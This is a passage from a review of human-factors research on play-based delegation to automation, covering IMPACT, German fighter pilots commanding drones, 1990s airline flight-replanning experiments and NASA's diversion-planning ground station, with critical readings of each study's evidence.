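They also asked ten drone pilots to talk through four scenarios, from an uneventful flight to several different emergencies at once. The pilots' estimates of how many aircraft one person could normally manage averaged 12.8 and ranged from 5 to 20. Most wanted high automation with the option to take control, and two wanted full automation in every scenario. Nobody managed a dozen aircraft in this exercise, and the fourfold range suggests that the pilots were partly guessing.

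### How IMPACT carries out a play

The US Air Force Research Laboratory built a more complete play-calling system, the Intelligent Multi-UxV Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies, or IMPACT. It is a prototype control station from which one person defends a base with unmanned aircraft, ground vehicles and boats. Frost, Ruff and Behymer (2022), in *Lessons Learned and Future Direction of a Teaming Interface*, describe what happens when the operator wants to watch a building from the air:

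1. The operator calls an air surveillance play for that building.
2. A software agent recommends a vehicle, taking into account the time each would need to get there, its fuel use and similar factors.
3. A cooperative control algorithm works out the best route, avoiding no-fly zones.
4. A monitoring program follows the play and alerts the operator if, for example, the vehicle will not arrive on time.

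The 2002 Playbook had a single planner, while IMPACT uses separate programs to choose the vehicle and the route. The vehicle choice is a recommendation, so the operator can presumably pick another, perhaps because the recommended drone will be needed elsewhere in ten minutes. That need may be obvious to the operator but missing from the agent's figures on fuel and distance.

The fourth step adds monitoring that Miller's early prototypes lacked, and applies his idea that the operator's order should determine what the automation reports. But the monitor can only raise alarms about things its designers programmed it to measure. A lateness alert, for example, would not go off if a drone arrived on time but filmed the wrong side of the building.

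IMPACT's first evaluation had seven participants, as Heilemann, Lindner and Schulte note in *Experimental evaluation of tasking and teaming design patterns for human delegation* (2021). That is enough to find serious interface faults, but too few to measure anything except large differences in performance.

### Keeping track of tasks and plays

When plays are quick to call, an operator can have many running at once and may lose track of why each one started. For example, an operator responding to a report of an intruder might call one play to send a drone to look and another to send a ground vehicle to block a road. Both belong to the same task, but the display shows them as separate plays.

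Frost and colleagues describe the Task Manager, a part of IMPACT meant to help the operator manage tasks. It showed tasks as icons in rows ordered by priority. Each icon's outline showed whether the task belonged to the operator, a teammate or both. Clicking an icon opened a window with the message that had prompted the task, the time since it began and its subtasks. The operator could trade subtasks with a teammate.

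Twenty-four people used the Task Manager in a base-defence simulation, half with a human teammate and half with an autonomous one. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated it 4.46 for how well it prioritised tasks, 4.42 for how clear the next steps were and 4.38 for its overall look and feel. The icons scored lowest, at 4.04, and opinions about them varied most, even though earlier research had found them intuitive and easy to tell apart. These are good ratings, but participants needed the tool to coordinate at all, and the ratings don't show whether it improved the defence of the base.

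The participants' complaints are more instructive. They wanted three changes:

- to see how far each task had progressed without opening a window;
- to see more easily which plays served which task;
- to see at a glance who was responsible for what.

The designers kept all the functions and changed how the display presented them. Each icon now has a bar underneath with one section per subtask, which fills in when that subtask is complete. Tasks are grouped in columns by who has them. By default the operator sees only their own and shared tasks, because participants agreed they wanted access to their teammates' tasks but disagreed about always displaying them.

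The new design also assigns colours by task instead of by play. IMPACT had given plays different colours so that an operator could match a play on the map with the same play on another display. In the new design, every play called for a task takes that task's colour, which addresses the complaint about matching plays to tasks. But this could make plays harder to tell apart, since the drone and the ground vehicle sent after the same intruder would share a colour. With many tasks under way, the designers might also run out of colours that people can easily distinguish.

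Frost and colleagues had not tested the redesign when they published it. They proposed comparing it with the original, and expected participants to prefer the redesign and be more effective with it. They also wanted to let one operator borrow another's vehicle for a fixed time or a particular task, much as Fern's pairs had handed aircraft back and forth.

Operators can also call plays by speaking, which leaves their hands and eyes free for the cameras. The 2009 flight demonstration included voice-recognition control from the US Air Force. Such a demonstration shows that voice can work, but testing whether it is better than a mouse would require comparing their speed and how often each produces the wrong play, including in noise and with other radio traffic. A misheard command matters more with plays than with waypoints, because one call may redirect several vehicles.

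### Fighter pilots commanding drones

The NASA experiment with pairs used gamers, but Heilemann and colleagues at the Bundeswehr University Munich tested eight German Air Force pilots, four from the Eurofighter and four from the Tornado. Each pilot flew a fighter in a simulated cockpit and commanded unmanned combat aircraft. The simulator automated much of the flying, so the pilots mainly managed the mission.

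To give an order, a pilot picked a target on the screen, chose a task from a menu and adjusted its settings if necessary. The pilot then placed the task on a timeline that showed what each aircraft would do and when. A planning program, the "planner agent", could do some or all of that last step.

| Delegation level | What the pilot specifies | What the planner works out |
|---|---|---|
| Team | The task | Which aircraft does it, and when |
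| Vehicle | The task and the aircraft | Where the task fits in that aircraft's schedule |
| Position | The task, the aircraft and the order of its tasks | The timing |
| Time | The task, the aircraft and the exact start | How to adjust the rest of the plan |

The pilot could also give a "team task", a single order that the planner split into tasks for several aircraft. Team tasks are the closest thing in the experiment to calling a play, and Heilemann and colleagues compare them to the high-level plays of a Playbook.

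The planner also kept the schedule consistent. Suppose a strike by one drone depends on another drone finishing its reconnaissance. If the pilot inserts a new job before the reconnaissance, the planner delays both the reconnaissance and the strike. A pilot without the planner had to notice that these delays were needed and make them by hand.

Each pilot flew two missions with the planner and two without it. Heilemann and colleagues found that delegating a task took 0.9 seconds less on average with the planner (95 percent confidence interval 0.28 to 1.62). That average saving is small for a pilot, but it was larger when other tasks depended on the new one. Manual planning then took much longer, and the planner removed most of the delay.

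Before calculating the average, the researchers discarded every delegation that took more than 20 seconds. Most of those came from manual planning, so the planner's true advantage was probably larger than reported. However, they treated more than 400 delegations from only eight pilots as independent observations, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

Team tasks saved more time. Pilots used them in 81 percent of the situations that called for several aircraft to work together, and planning with them took 9.5 seconds less on average than assigning each task separately. Pilots lost part of that saving if they then had to move one of the tasks to a different aircraft.

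The planner distributed 105 tasks in this way, and pilots moved nine of them. Three pilots made all nine changes, and every task they moved was one the planner had given to the pilot's own fighter. Heilemann and colleagues conclude that pilots can identify and correct the planner's wrong decisions, but the evidence for that is thin. The three pilots did not want to do these tasks themselves, which is a matter of preference, and a task assigned to one's own aircraft is hard to overlook. Nobody moved a task from one drone to another, and the experiment does not show whether this was because the planner's choices among the drones were good enough or because the pilots did not examine them closely.

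Pilots made three planning errors without the planner and two with it. They took about 180 seconds to find and fix an error without it and about 20 seconds with it, because the planner pointed out the conflict. There were only five errors, so the researchers rightly did not test whether the difference was significant.

When assigning individual tasks, most pilots preferred to choose both the aircraft and the order of its tasks. Some did so almost every time, others usually chose only the aircraft, and one used the position and team levels but never the vehicle level. The pilots said the choice of levels was useful, and their behaviour fits the mix of short and detailed commands that worked best in RoboFlag. But the researchers didn't test a version with a single fixed level, so they could not show that the choice improved performance.

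In a second experiment, each pilot flew six complete missions of increasing difficulty, some of them with a swarm. The pilot commanded the swarm through one program that passed orders on to its members. Delegating and monitoring took about as much effort with a swarm as without one. All the pilots could operate the system effectively, and none felt overwhelmed. The experiment didn't compare the system with another, so it shows only that the design is workable.

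The pilots trusted the unmanned aircraft so much that they monitored them only minimally. Heilemann and colleagues count this as a success, but it could equally be the start of complacency. They wrote that future studies should be more realistic by making the planner and the aircraft fail sometimes.

The researchers also concluded that delegation may take too long in time-critical situations, even with the planner's help. They suggested that in those situations the planner would have to help create the plan instead of waiting for the pilot's order, an approach they had already tried in simulated encounters with threats. Some pilots preferred never to receive tasks from the planner, and Heilemann and colleagues proposed that it should either let pilots set such preferences or learn them itself.

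## What happens when a situation fits no play?

When no play fits, the operator has to notice the mismatch and then steer by hand, change a play or work out a new plan. Noticing is often the harder part, and the experiments described so far provide little evidence about it. Heilemann and colleagues left planner failures to future studies, and NASA's scripted events had matching plays. More useful evidence comes from flight-planning experiments of the early 1990s, in which a computer gave airline pilots a poor route and researchers recorded how the pilots responded.

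### Three ways a play can fail

A play can let the operator down because:

- the library has no play for the situation;
- a play exists but fits the situation poorly;
- the play fits at first, but conditions change while it is running.

A missing play is the easiest of these to notice. An operator of the 2002 combat-aircraft prototype who wanted drones to escort a rescue helicopter would find nothing suitable among its three top-level plays. But a busy operator may call the closest play and hope it works, which replaces the missing play with a poorly fitting one.

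A poorly fitting play gives no such signal. The planner accepts the command, returns a complete plan and reports no conflict, because it checks the plan only against the limits that engineers put into its model. Suppose a diversion program rates hospitals by their trauma care, and a passenger goes into premature labour. The program could give its top ranking to an airport whose nearest hospital has no neonatal unit. The screen would look normal, so the operator would catch the mistake only by knowing what the patient needed and checking whether the ranking accounted for it.

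An operator may have good reason to choose a play, only for conditions to change during execution. A thunderstorm might drift towards the chosen airport, or a headwind might use up some of the fuel reserve. IMPACT, the US Air Force's base-defence system, alerts the operator when a vehicle will not arrive on time, so a headwind would probably trigger an alert. If no program measures the change, the operator gets no alert and the display still shows a play in progress. The operator then has to notice that the plan no longer fits the situation, perhaps while running several other plays.

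### Three designs for replanning a flight

In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) studied how pilots reroute around bad weather. They wanted to know how pilots cope with a situation that a brittle planner's designers did not anticipate.

Thirty male pilots from eight major airlines volunteered, with an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Each spent about three hours on the study, half of it in training. One monitor showed the route on a map of the United States, with the current weather and a one-hour forecast. The other showed the fuel, time, turbulence and altitude for each leg, and let the pilot compare up to four routes.

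The researchers randomly assigned ten pilots to each of three designs:

1. *Sketching only.* The pilot drew a route by clicking on navigation points, and the computer worked out the altitudes, arrival time and remaining fuel.
2. *Constraint tool.* The pilot could also set a destination and the most turbulence and precipitation he would accept, then ask for the shortest route within those limits.
3. *Automatic suggestion.* The pilot had both of these tools, but the computer also proposed a route as soon as it detected a problem with the original one. It assumed that the pilot would accept no turbulence and no precipitation.

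None of these designs is a Playbook. The constraint tool comes closest, because the pilot asks for a certain kind of route and the computer fills in the rest.

Every pilot worked through the same four cases in the same order. In case 2, where the computer's advice was sound, a line of thunderstorms lay across a flight from Oakland to Joliet. The storm cell to the south looked smaller, but there were headwinds to the south and tailwinds to the north. Four of the ten sketching-only pilots chose southern routes, which used about 3 percent more fuel and took about eight minutes longer. Three pilots in that group never looked at the winds. Nine of the ten pilots with the constraint tool chose northern routes, as did all ten who received an automatic suggestion.

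### When the computer's route was poor

In Case 3, the pilot had just left Cheyenne for San Antonio and faced scattered thunderstorms. Some reached 43,000 feet, and his aircraft could climb only to 33,000. With limits of no turbulence and no precipitation, the program proposed an eastern route. It ran between two severe storms that could grow and merge, and it passed extremely close to the forecast position of an intense one. The program proposed this route because it did not account for uncertainty in the forecast. If the pilot allowed light turbulence and light precipitation, it proposed a western route, which the researchers considered much better.

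Pilots in the automatic group saw the eastern route as soon as the case began. The table gives the number of pilots out of ten in each group, and includes Cases 1 and 2 for comparison.

| What the pilots did | Sketching only | Constraint tool | Automatic suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: chose the computer's (reasonable) route | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Case 1: drew up routes on both sides of the storm | 4 | 0 | 0 |
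| Case 2: drew up routes on both sides of the storm | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Case 3: chose the computer's (poor) eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Case 3: drew up more than one kind of route | 5 | 3 | 9 |

Four of the ten pilots who received the poor suggestion accepted it, while one of the ten who had only the sketching tool arrived at the same route by himself. Layton and colleagues conclude that a design can induce 40 percent of pilots to choose a poor plan, which is too strong, since 10 percent chose it without any suggestion. The paper gives no significance test for this three-pilot difference. By Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 30 percent of the time. The Case 1 result is much firmer, since the researchers calculated a probability below 0.4 percent for the differences in the routes that pilots chose.

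Case 3 also came third for everyone. By then, the pilots with computer help had seen the program suggest two reasonable routes and may have become less watchful, as people do with automation that has worked well for them. Because the order was fixed, the experiment cannot show how much this mattered.

The same group later compared the three designs with airline dispatchers as well as pilots. *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems* (Smith, McCoy and Layton, 1997) reports on 27 dispatchers and 30 pilots, though the pilots are probably those of the 1994 paper. The researchers wanted to test the usual "safety valve" for a brittle system, letting a person make the final decision. They found that a recommendation can weaken this safeguard if it appears while the person is still working on the problem. It influenced both how people assessed the situation and how they evaluated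 the alternatives.

### Why an early suggestion narrowed the search

Case 1, in which a storm blocked a flight from Portland to the Chicago area, provides the clearest explanation. All 30 pilots went north of the storm. The computer's route then turned south fairly early and passed close to the storm's edge. Six of the ten sketching-only pilots chose a more cautious route that stayed north for longer.

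These pilots had to build a route one leg at a time. When they reached the point where the computer's route turned south, they had to choose the next leg, so they zoomed in on that part of the map. They saw how close the southern leg came to the forecast storm, and some began to ask what would happen if the forecast was wrong. One wondered aloud how much farther north he could go. Eighteen of the 20 pilots with the other designs never had to choose a leg there. They looked at a finished route on the national map, often without displaying the airways, and judged that it was fine.

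So the suggestion removed the step at which a pilot would naturally have met the problem. Layton and colleagues therefore reject "overreliance" as an explanation. The word implies that the pilots were lazy or too trusting, and it doesn't help a designer decide what to change. The researchers missed the problem too. They had predicted in general terms that pilots who received suggestions would think less about uncertain forecasts, but they did not realise beforehand that this would matter in Case 1.

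Case 3 is harder to explain by a narrower search, because the automatic group explored the most. Nine of its ten pilots drew up more than one kind of route. Several produced the western route, checked its predicted turbulence, saw that some altitudes were rough in the last third of the flight, and rejected it. They found no other alternative and went back to the computer's eastern route. One said after the session that he would have preferred the western route.

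These pilots compared the routes on a display of predicted turbulence, which was bound to favour the eastern route because the program had built it to avoid that turbulence. The eastern route's real weakness was that the storms might not behave as predicted, and the pilots showed no sign of having considered this. They tested the western route strictly but kept the eastern one by default. An operator who checks a play's plan only against the figures that the planner used may make the same mistake.

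### Going back to manual control

The simplest remedy is to let the operator take over, but the experiment's evidence for this is mixed. In Case 3, only one sketching-only pilot chose the poor eastern route. However, pilots in the automatic group had the same sketching tool, and most of them used it, but four of the group then accepted that route. Manual control therefore seems to work better as the starting point than as a fallback, when the computer's answer is already on the screen.

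Planning by hand can also take many attempts or produce a poor route. Two sketching-only pilots each made six attempts before settling on a route in Case 3. Another went east around the entire storm system and used 24 percent more fuel than the western route needed. He chose one leg at a time, each leading away from the nearest storms, and never compared the full eastern and western routes. He was also looking at the forecast when he needed the current weather, since he would fly the first legs almost at once.

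A rough calculation shows how the balance depends on how often the computer is wrong. In Case 2, sketching only cost four pilots in ten about eight minutes, or 3.2 minutes per flight on average. In Case 3, the automatic suggestion led three more pilots in ten to accept a poor route. Suppose that a fraction *p* of all flights resembles Case 3, and that flying the poor route is as bad as a delay of *C* minutes. The suggestions break even when

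0.3 × *p* × *C* = 3.2 × (1 − *p*)

If one flight in ten resembles Case 3, *C* is 96 minutes. If one in a hundred does, *C* is 1,056 minutes, or more than 17 hours. The inputs come from groups of ten pilots, so the exact figures mean little. But they show why a designer might reasonably keep the suggestions in an ordinary scheduling tool and still worry about them near severe thunderstorms, where a bad route can do far more harm than a delay.

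Manual control also requires an operator who can still do the job. These pilots had thousands of hours of experience. An operator who has called plays for years and rarely planned a route may do worse than they did, and will probably have to take over at a difficult moment.

### Composing a new play

An operator could also build the play that the library lacks, although the 2002 prototype allowed only tailoring of its existing top-level plays. The constraint tool provides indirect evidence about tailoring. In Case 3, a pilot who changed two settings to allow light turbulence and light precipitation would receive the western route, which was better. One pilot in the constraint group first asked for a perfectly smooth and dry route and received the eastern one. He then looked at the weather again, sketched a western route, compared it with a second western route, and chose the first. Three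 others in the group could also have used the tool to get a better plan, but they did not doubt the eastern route enough to do so and flew it.

Composing a play also takes time, which an operator in an emergency may not have. It may be quicker to call the parts of plays that fit and steer the rest by hand. RoboFlag players did best when they could combine plays with waypoints, though the experimenters did not deliberately leave out a play the players needed.

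### Letting the operator plan first

If an early suggestion shapes people's judgement, the designer could have the operator draw up a plan before the computer displays its own for comparison. Layton and colleagues did not test this arrangement. Their sketching-only pilots made their own plans but never received a suggested route, so they provide evidence only about the first step. Showing the computer's route afterwards might repair the weakness found in Case 2, because a pilot who had chosen the slower southern route would see a faster northern one beside it. It could also persuade a pilot to abandon a good route for a poor one.

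A less drastic approach is to support planning as it happens. Zhang (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, attributes many problems with decision aids to designs that deliver a complete recommendation and ignore the rest of the decision process. An earlier study by Zhang and colleagues treated the decision to divert as a process that runs through the whole flight. Pilots keep track of their situation and prepare a plan B even when nothing is wrong, and the study found it promising to support them with unobtrusive hints. A pilot who had received such hints would already have a fallback in mind when an emergency came. *Beyond Recommendations* notes that few studies had compared alternatives of this kind with ordinary recommendations, and it reports one that did so for diversions, with 32 professional pilots in a realistic setting.

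Layton and colleagues proposed another way to keep pilots thinking. The computer would offer the best route on each side of the storm, and the pilot would have to look at the weather to choose between them. They presented this as speculation and warned that pilots might fixate on the routes offered and miss a better one, or fail to see that all of them were poor. The battlefield experiment by Rovira and colleagues partly supports this concern, since wrong advice reduced accuracy even when the software displayed its best three options. But those options were the top three in a single ranking, whereas routes on opposite sides of a storm differ in kind and may provoke more thought.

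### Warning at the edge of competence

Ideally the software would alert the operator when it could not handle a situation. Layton and colleagues suggested, but did not test, a warning for any route that ran too close to a developing storm or a rule that kept the computer from proposing such a route.

The program could have given a warning of this kind in Case 3. The eastern route passed extremely close to a forecast storm, and the program had the forecast, so it could have measured the distance. Its designers chose the case because they knew it ignored uncertainty. A warning works well for a known weakness like this, but it cannot work for a need that nobody thought of, such as the neonatal unit in the hospital example. The designers would have to know about the need to write the warning, and if they knew about it, they could usually add it to the ranking instead.

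Warnings also distract pilots. Storms often develop near a flight's route, and pilots would soon learn to dismiss the alerts if they got one for every storm. A narrower alert would interrupt them less but miss more of the dangerous storms. Finding the right threshold would require trials on realistic flights, with harmless storms as well as dangerous ones.

The alert seems most useful when conditions change during a play. At the start, the operator is already looking at the plan and may catch a mistake without help. Twenty minutes later, the operator is attending to other tasks, and the software may be the only thing still checking the plan against the weather.

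### Is an editable play less brittle?

Defenders of play-based delegation can answer that operators can adapt a play to situations where fixed automation would fail. They can add a waypoint, change the aircraft, choose a different route or ignore the play. Case 3 partly supports this argument. If the computer had sent its suggested route directly to the aircraft, all ten flights would have gone between the storms, but a person was free to change the route, and six flights did not go that way.

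Case 4 supports them more strongly. A single storm near Dallas was moving slowly northeast, across the shorter route around it. The southern route used about 2 percent more fuel and took three minutes longer, but stayed well clear of the storm. Ten of the 30 pilots went south, 17 went north and three kept to the original route at a higher altitude. Layton and colleagues considered none of these choices wrong, since pilots can reasonably differ over how much fuel a wider margin is worth. A program with one fixed set of priorities would have overruled many of them. An editable play handles such cases well because pilots already know what they want and only need a way to specify it.

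In Case 3, most of the pilots who flew the poor route after seeing it suggested could have changed it, and several had a better one on the screen, but they had no reason to doubt the suggestion. Editing gives an operator more ways to respond to a mismatch but does little to reveal it. It therefore helps most when the library has no suitable play or the operator disagrees with the plan's priorities, because the operator can see both problems. It helps least when the plan looks complete but rests on a false assumption.

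It is also incomplete when conditions change. The pilot who compared two western routes in Case 3 chose one knowing that he might have to modify it later, depending on the weather. He could do that easily with any of the three designs, provided he remembered to check.

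## How did plays work on NASA's experimental ground station?

When an operator selected a play on NASA's experimental ground station, a diversion planner started with weights that the designers had chosen for that kind of event. A checklist divided the work between the operator and the automation. Six dispatchers and pilots tried the station in a simulator study that Brandt and colleagues published in 2017. They strongly preferred the version that explained the planner's ranking and let them change its weights, but took longer to send each new route with it. Both versions had plays, so the study did not test whether plays help.

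### Why NASA turned to plays

NASA built its first ground stations for a remote operator who would do some of the second pilot's work on an airliner with only one pilot aboard. *Human-Automation Teaming*, by Battiste, Lachter and colleagues, describes how the design changed over several experiments. In the first, ten two-pilot crews flew both side by side and from separate stations. When the pilots were apart, they were less certain who was controlling the aircraft and whether the other had finished entering a change, so NASA added indicators of who was responsible for each task.

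The researchers later added more automation, including a program that recommended diversion airports. Five dispatchers and five pilots used it to look after a whole fleet. They found it useful but had serious trouble with its risk ratings. One participant could not tell whether the program prioritised weather, distance or time, and so relied more on personal judgement.

This distrust led NASA to make the automation act more like a crew member. The researchers drew three tenets from crew resource management, the airline practice of training crews to work as a team. The tenets were transparency (the operator can see the automation's reasoning), bi-directional communication (operator and automation can each contribute goals and information), and operator direction (the operator decides who does what). NASA used plays to put the third tenet into practice.

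There was already some evidence for the first. In *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, Sadler, Battiste and colleagues had 12 airline pilots use the planner to divert six aircraft in each of six scenarios. At the lowest level of explanation, the pilots saw the recommended runway and basic facts about it. The middle level added the planner's estimate of the chance of landing on the first attempt, and the highest level added the reasons for that estimate. When the planner explained more, pilots trusted it more, accepted more of its recommendations, and checked them less often against weather reports and approach charts.

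Checking less did no harm in this experiment because the recommended runway was always the best available by the planner's estimate. The experiment does not show whether pilots who receive a full explanation would still catch a bad recommendation.

### From an alert to a new route

The operator's main display listed up to 30 aircraft. Software monitored each flight and raised an alert if the aircraft strayed from its route or clearance, if bad weather lay ahead, if the destination closed, if a system failed, or if the pilot did not acknowledge a warning in the cockpit. Red meant the problem needed attention at once, amber meant it could wait, and green meant the alert was only advisory. A second label showed whether the operator needed to act or whether the pilot or somebody else was already responsible. The operator could therefore leave most flights alone, but the software could not detect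 every problem. If a passenger fell ill, for example, the pilot had to call on the radio.

The operator and pilot discussed the problem, and if the aircraft had to divert, the operator called one of the 13 plays. *Measuring the Effectiveness of Human Autonomy Teaming* (Strybel, Keeler and colleagues) lists eight of the scenario events, including a lavatory fire, a fire in a wheel well, an open cargo door, failed anti-skid brakes, and bad weather at the destination. Once the operator and pilot had agreed on an airport, the operator sent the route to the aircraft over a digital link, and the pilot asked air traffic control to approve it. The operator then turned the aircraft's label back to green or left it raised as a reminder to keep watching.

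These plays were much simpler than Airfield Denial in the 2002 Playbook, with no optional subtasks or alternative methods. Brandt and colleagues call their checklists simple and were working to add branch points and varying levels of automation. For example, a branch point would let the medical play take a different course if a doctor on board stabilised the patient.

NASA's plays went further than the early Playbook by combining a plan with a policy. The checklist is the plan, and the weights are a policy in Miller's sense because they set how much each kind of outcome is worth. Miller had written that no system yet combined policies with his other methods of delegation. The ground station did so in a modest way, with one set of priorities for each play.

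### How the planner ranks airports

NASA's planner, the Autonomous Constrained Flight Planner (ACFP), grew out of the Emergency Landing Planner, an earlier cockpit tool for damaged aircraft. According to Lachter and colleagues, the earlier tool considered every runway within 150 miles, treated storms and terrain as obstacles, searched for a path to each runway, estimated the risk of each path, and produced an ordered list in under ten seconds.

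To estimate risk, it multiplied probabilities. For one leg of a route, the formula was:

chance of success = (P<sub>stable</sub> × P<sub>wx</sub><sup>S</sup>)<sup>D</sup>

P<sub>stable</sub> is the chance of successfully flying one nautical mile in stable flight, and P<sub>wx</sub> is the same chance in light weather. D is the distance, and S is presumably the severity of the weather. If P<sub>stable</sub> were 0.9999 and P<sub>wx</sub> were 0.999 (both invented figures), a 100-mile leg would have a 99 percent chance of success in clear air (S = 0) and about a 90 percent chance in light weather (S = 1).

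The program multiplied the legs' scores together, and it rated the approach and the runway in a similar way. A runway's score was the product of five others, for length, width, surface, landing speed and crosswind. A runway that scored 0.95 on all five would get 0.77, so a runway with several slight weaknesses could rank below one with a single obvious fault.

In a 2010 simulator test, five pilot teams each flew 16 scenarios with damaged aircraft. In bad weather, their decisions were much faster and somewhat better with the tool.

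Dispatchers also divert aircraft that are in no danger, so the ground version covered a much wider area and included medical care, maintenance, passenger facilities and connecting flights. The program used weights to compare problems such as missed connections with risks to the aircraft, and each play supplied its own set of weights.

The first version displayed its ratings as numbers, which pilots found misleading. One likely reason is that pilots could misread what the numbers measured. In Sadler's experiment, a 55 percent chance of success referred to landing on the first attempt. If that failed, the pilot could usually go around and try again, but a worried pilot could read the figure as a 45 percent chance of a crash. The designers replaced the scores with descriptions in English and familiar units, such as the distance to a hospital in nautical miles.

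### Changing the answer with a slider

In the medical emergency, the planner put Cheyenne ahead of Denver, and the operator could change the play's weights with sliders on the screen.

Brandt and colleagues do not give the formula that combines the factors into an overall score. The simplest method would be to multiply each airport's rating on each factor by that factor's weight and add the results. The figures below are illustrative, with ratings from 0 to 10.

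| | Weight set by the play | Weight after the operator's change | Cheyenne's rating | Denver's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to medical care | 5 | 3 | 9 | 5 |
| Arrival time | 4 | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Fuel | 1 | 1 | 6 | 8 |
| **Total with the play's weights** | | | **75** | **69** |
| **Total after the change** | | | **57** | **59** |

With the play's weights, Cheyenne ranks first because its trauma centre is so close. If the pilot then reports that an ambulance crew can start treating the passenger beside the runway at either airport, the distance to the hospital matters less. The operator lowers its weight from 5 to 3, and Denver moves ahead. In this example, the ranking reverses when that weight falls below 3.5.

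An operator can make this correction in seconds without knowing how the planner works out a route. But the operator has to turn a medical judgement into a slider position, and the right position isn't obvious. The patient cares about the total time until treatment, which is the flight time plus the ambulance ride. Displaying that total might help more than separate weights for the two parts.

Sliders also let an operator who already prefers Denver lower the medical weight until Denver ranks first, then treat the new ranking as confirmation. They change only the importance of factors the planner already has, so they can't fix brittleness caused by a missing factor.

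### What six participants thought of it

The participants were four dispatchers, with a median of 11 years' experience, and two airline pilots with more than 10,000 flying hours each. After about three and a half hours of training, each participant ran two 50-minute scenarios with about six diversions per scenario. Members of the research team played the pilots and set off the emergencies.

In one scenario, the "HAT condition", participants had the electronic checklist, the table of factors behind the ranking, and the sliders. In the "No HAT" condition, they had a paper checklist and a ranked list of airports without the factors or weights. The researchers varied which condition came first. After each scenario, participants rated several statements from 1 to 9. A 5 meant that they neither agreed nor disagreed, except on the confidence questions, where it meant "confident".

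| Statement | HAT | No HAT | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| I would rely on the planner without hesitation | 5.67 | 5.17 | .41 |
| I would rely on it for a very hard, rushed task | 8.00 | 7.33 | .24 |
| The diversions it recommended were acceptable | 6.67 | 5.33 | .12 |
| I am confident that its recommendations were appropriate | 6.67 | 5.33 | .17 |
| I am confident that the diversions I chose were appropriate | 7.83 | 6.33 | .01 |

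Every average favoured the HAT condition, but only the last difference was statistically significant. The differences in the third and fourth rows are almost as large, but with six participants who disagreed widely, the test could easily miss a real effect of that size.

Greater confidence is an improvement only if the decisions were at least as good, and Brandt and colleagues report no score for the quality of the diversions. The last two rows also differ, with the clearest gain in people's confidence in their own choices. This suggests that the factors and weights helped people check their own reasoning as well as the planner's.

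At the end, all six participants said they preferred the displays of the HAT condition. On a scale where 9 meant a full preference for that condition, the average was 8.50 overall and 8.33 for reducing workload. These figures probably overstate the advantage, because participants had practised on a system that its designers were visibly developing and could easily tell which version was supposed to be better.

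One dispatcher admitted forgetting the paper checklist when busy, but not the electronic one. Another participant still wanted both checklists. On average, participants did not prefer voice commands to the mouse. Voice input worked for some people but not others, and the station's spoken announcements sometimes played while the operator and the pilot were talking. Participants were also reluctant to let the planner choose an airport for them, and one thought it still "needs some TLC to be trusted."

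Brandt and colleagues also found that participants did not always understand the goal of a play. NASA defined a play as a plan for reaching a goal, but the operator saw a button, a checklist and a set of weights. An operator who doesn't know whether a weather play aims to save fuel or keep passengers near their destination can't easily judge its recommendation. Miller's early Playbook had a related weakness because its task model didn't explicitly state the purposes of tasks.

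### Slower diversions and a lighter workload

Strybel and colleagues measured the same six participants' behavior. They timed the diversions that had a clear beginning and end, about three per scenario, and used cameras to record where the participants looked.

| Average time per diversion | HAT | No HAT | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking at the planner | 53.6 s | 27.5 s | .009 |
| Looking at the traffic map | 38.0 s | 20.7 s | .10 |
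| Looking at other displays | 9.6 s | 15.5 s | .06 |
| Total | 101.2 s | 63.7 s | .026 |

Participants took 37.5 seconds longer per diversion in the HAT condition, an increase of almost 60 percent. Extra time looking at the planner made up about 70 percent of that increase. Moving the sliders explains only part of this extra looking time, because participants who left them alone still looked at the planner for 41.9 seconds, compared with 27.5 in the other condition (p = .08). They apparently spent time reading the reasons for a recommendation even when they changed nothing.

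Over six diversions, the extra time would total nearly four minutes of a 50-minute scenario. That may be worthwhile if it leads to better decisions. Strybel and colleagues ask whether it did, but the question can't be answered from their measurements. An airliner at cruising speed covers more than four nautical miles in 37 seconds, and that delay matters more with a fire on board than with a storm at the destination.

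Other aircraft may also get less attention. In one of NASA's earlier experiments, ground operators who were helping one captain stopped rerouting their other flights. Battiste and colleagues concluded that someone else should take over those flights in such cases. Longer diversions would make that handover necessary more often.

Participants in the HAT condition also spent less time looking at the other displays, such as the flight instruments, airport charts and the wider weather map, though the difference was not quite significant. Strybel and colleagues had suggested beforehand that time on these displays might indicate how much an operator was verifying the planner's advice. The result fits with Sadler's study, in which pilots checked less when the planner's advice came with an explanation. A table of factors may therefore encourage operators to examine the planner's figures more closely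 and consult fewer independent sources.

Despite the slower diversions, participants reported a lighter workload in the HAT condition. They rated their workload at regular intervals from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high), and the average was 1.7 in the HAT condition and 2.3 in the other. Lachter and colleagues call this difference marginally significant (p = .07), meaning it missed the usual threshold. Battiste and colleagues write that the eye-gaze data also showed a lower workload, but the published times suggest a higher one, unless a longer look at one display is easier than several short looks at different ones.

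That is possible, since collecting fuel, weather and hospital information from several places is tiring, and participants valued having it together. However, both averages were in the lower half of the scale, so these operators were not overloaded and had time to read for another half minute. The same table might feel like a burden if three aircraft needed help at once, a situation the experiment did not create.

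The participants' slider adjustments were a small test of the weights the designers had chosen. In the lavatory fire, five of the six participants adjusted the importance of distance. Two participants made changes for bad weather at an airport, one for the wheel-well fire, and one for the medical emergency. If nearly everyone corrects the same setting, the play probably has the wrong default, and each operator loses time correcting it during a fire. NASA could have used these adjustments to improve the play. Without the sliders, the designers might never have discovered the disagreement.

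### What the comparison leaves out

In both conditions, operators called plays, and the planner started in the same way and produced a ranked list. The experiment therefore tested a group of aids added to plays. It did not compare using plays with not using them.

The study also cannot separate the effects of those aids, because participants in the HAT condition received the electronic checklist, the factors and the sliders together. The checklist might explain most of the lower workload, and the factors most of the extra time. The two accounts of the study also differ on one part of the design. Brandt and colleagues write that a window on the map gave reasons for the recommendation in both conditions, whereas Strybel and colleagues write that in the No HAT condition the window contained only the airport's weather broadcast. If Strybel and colleagues are right, the two conditions differed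 by more than the main paper suggests.

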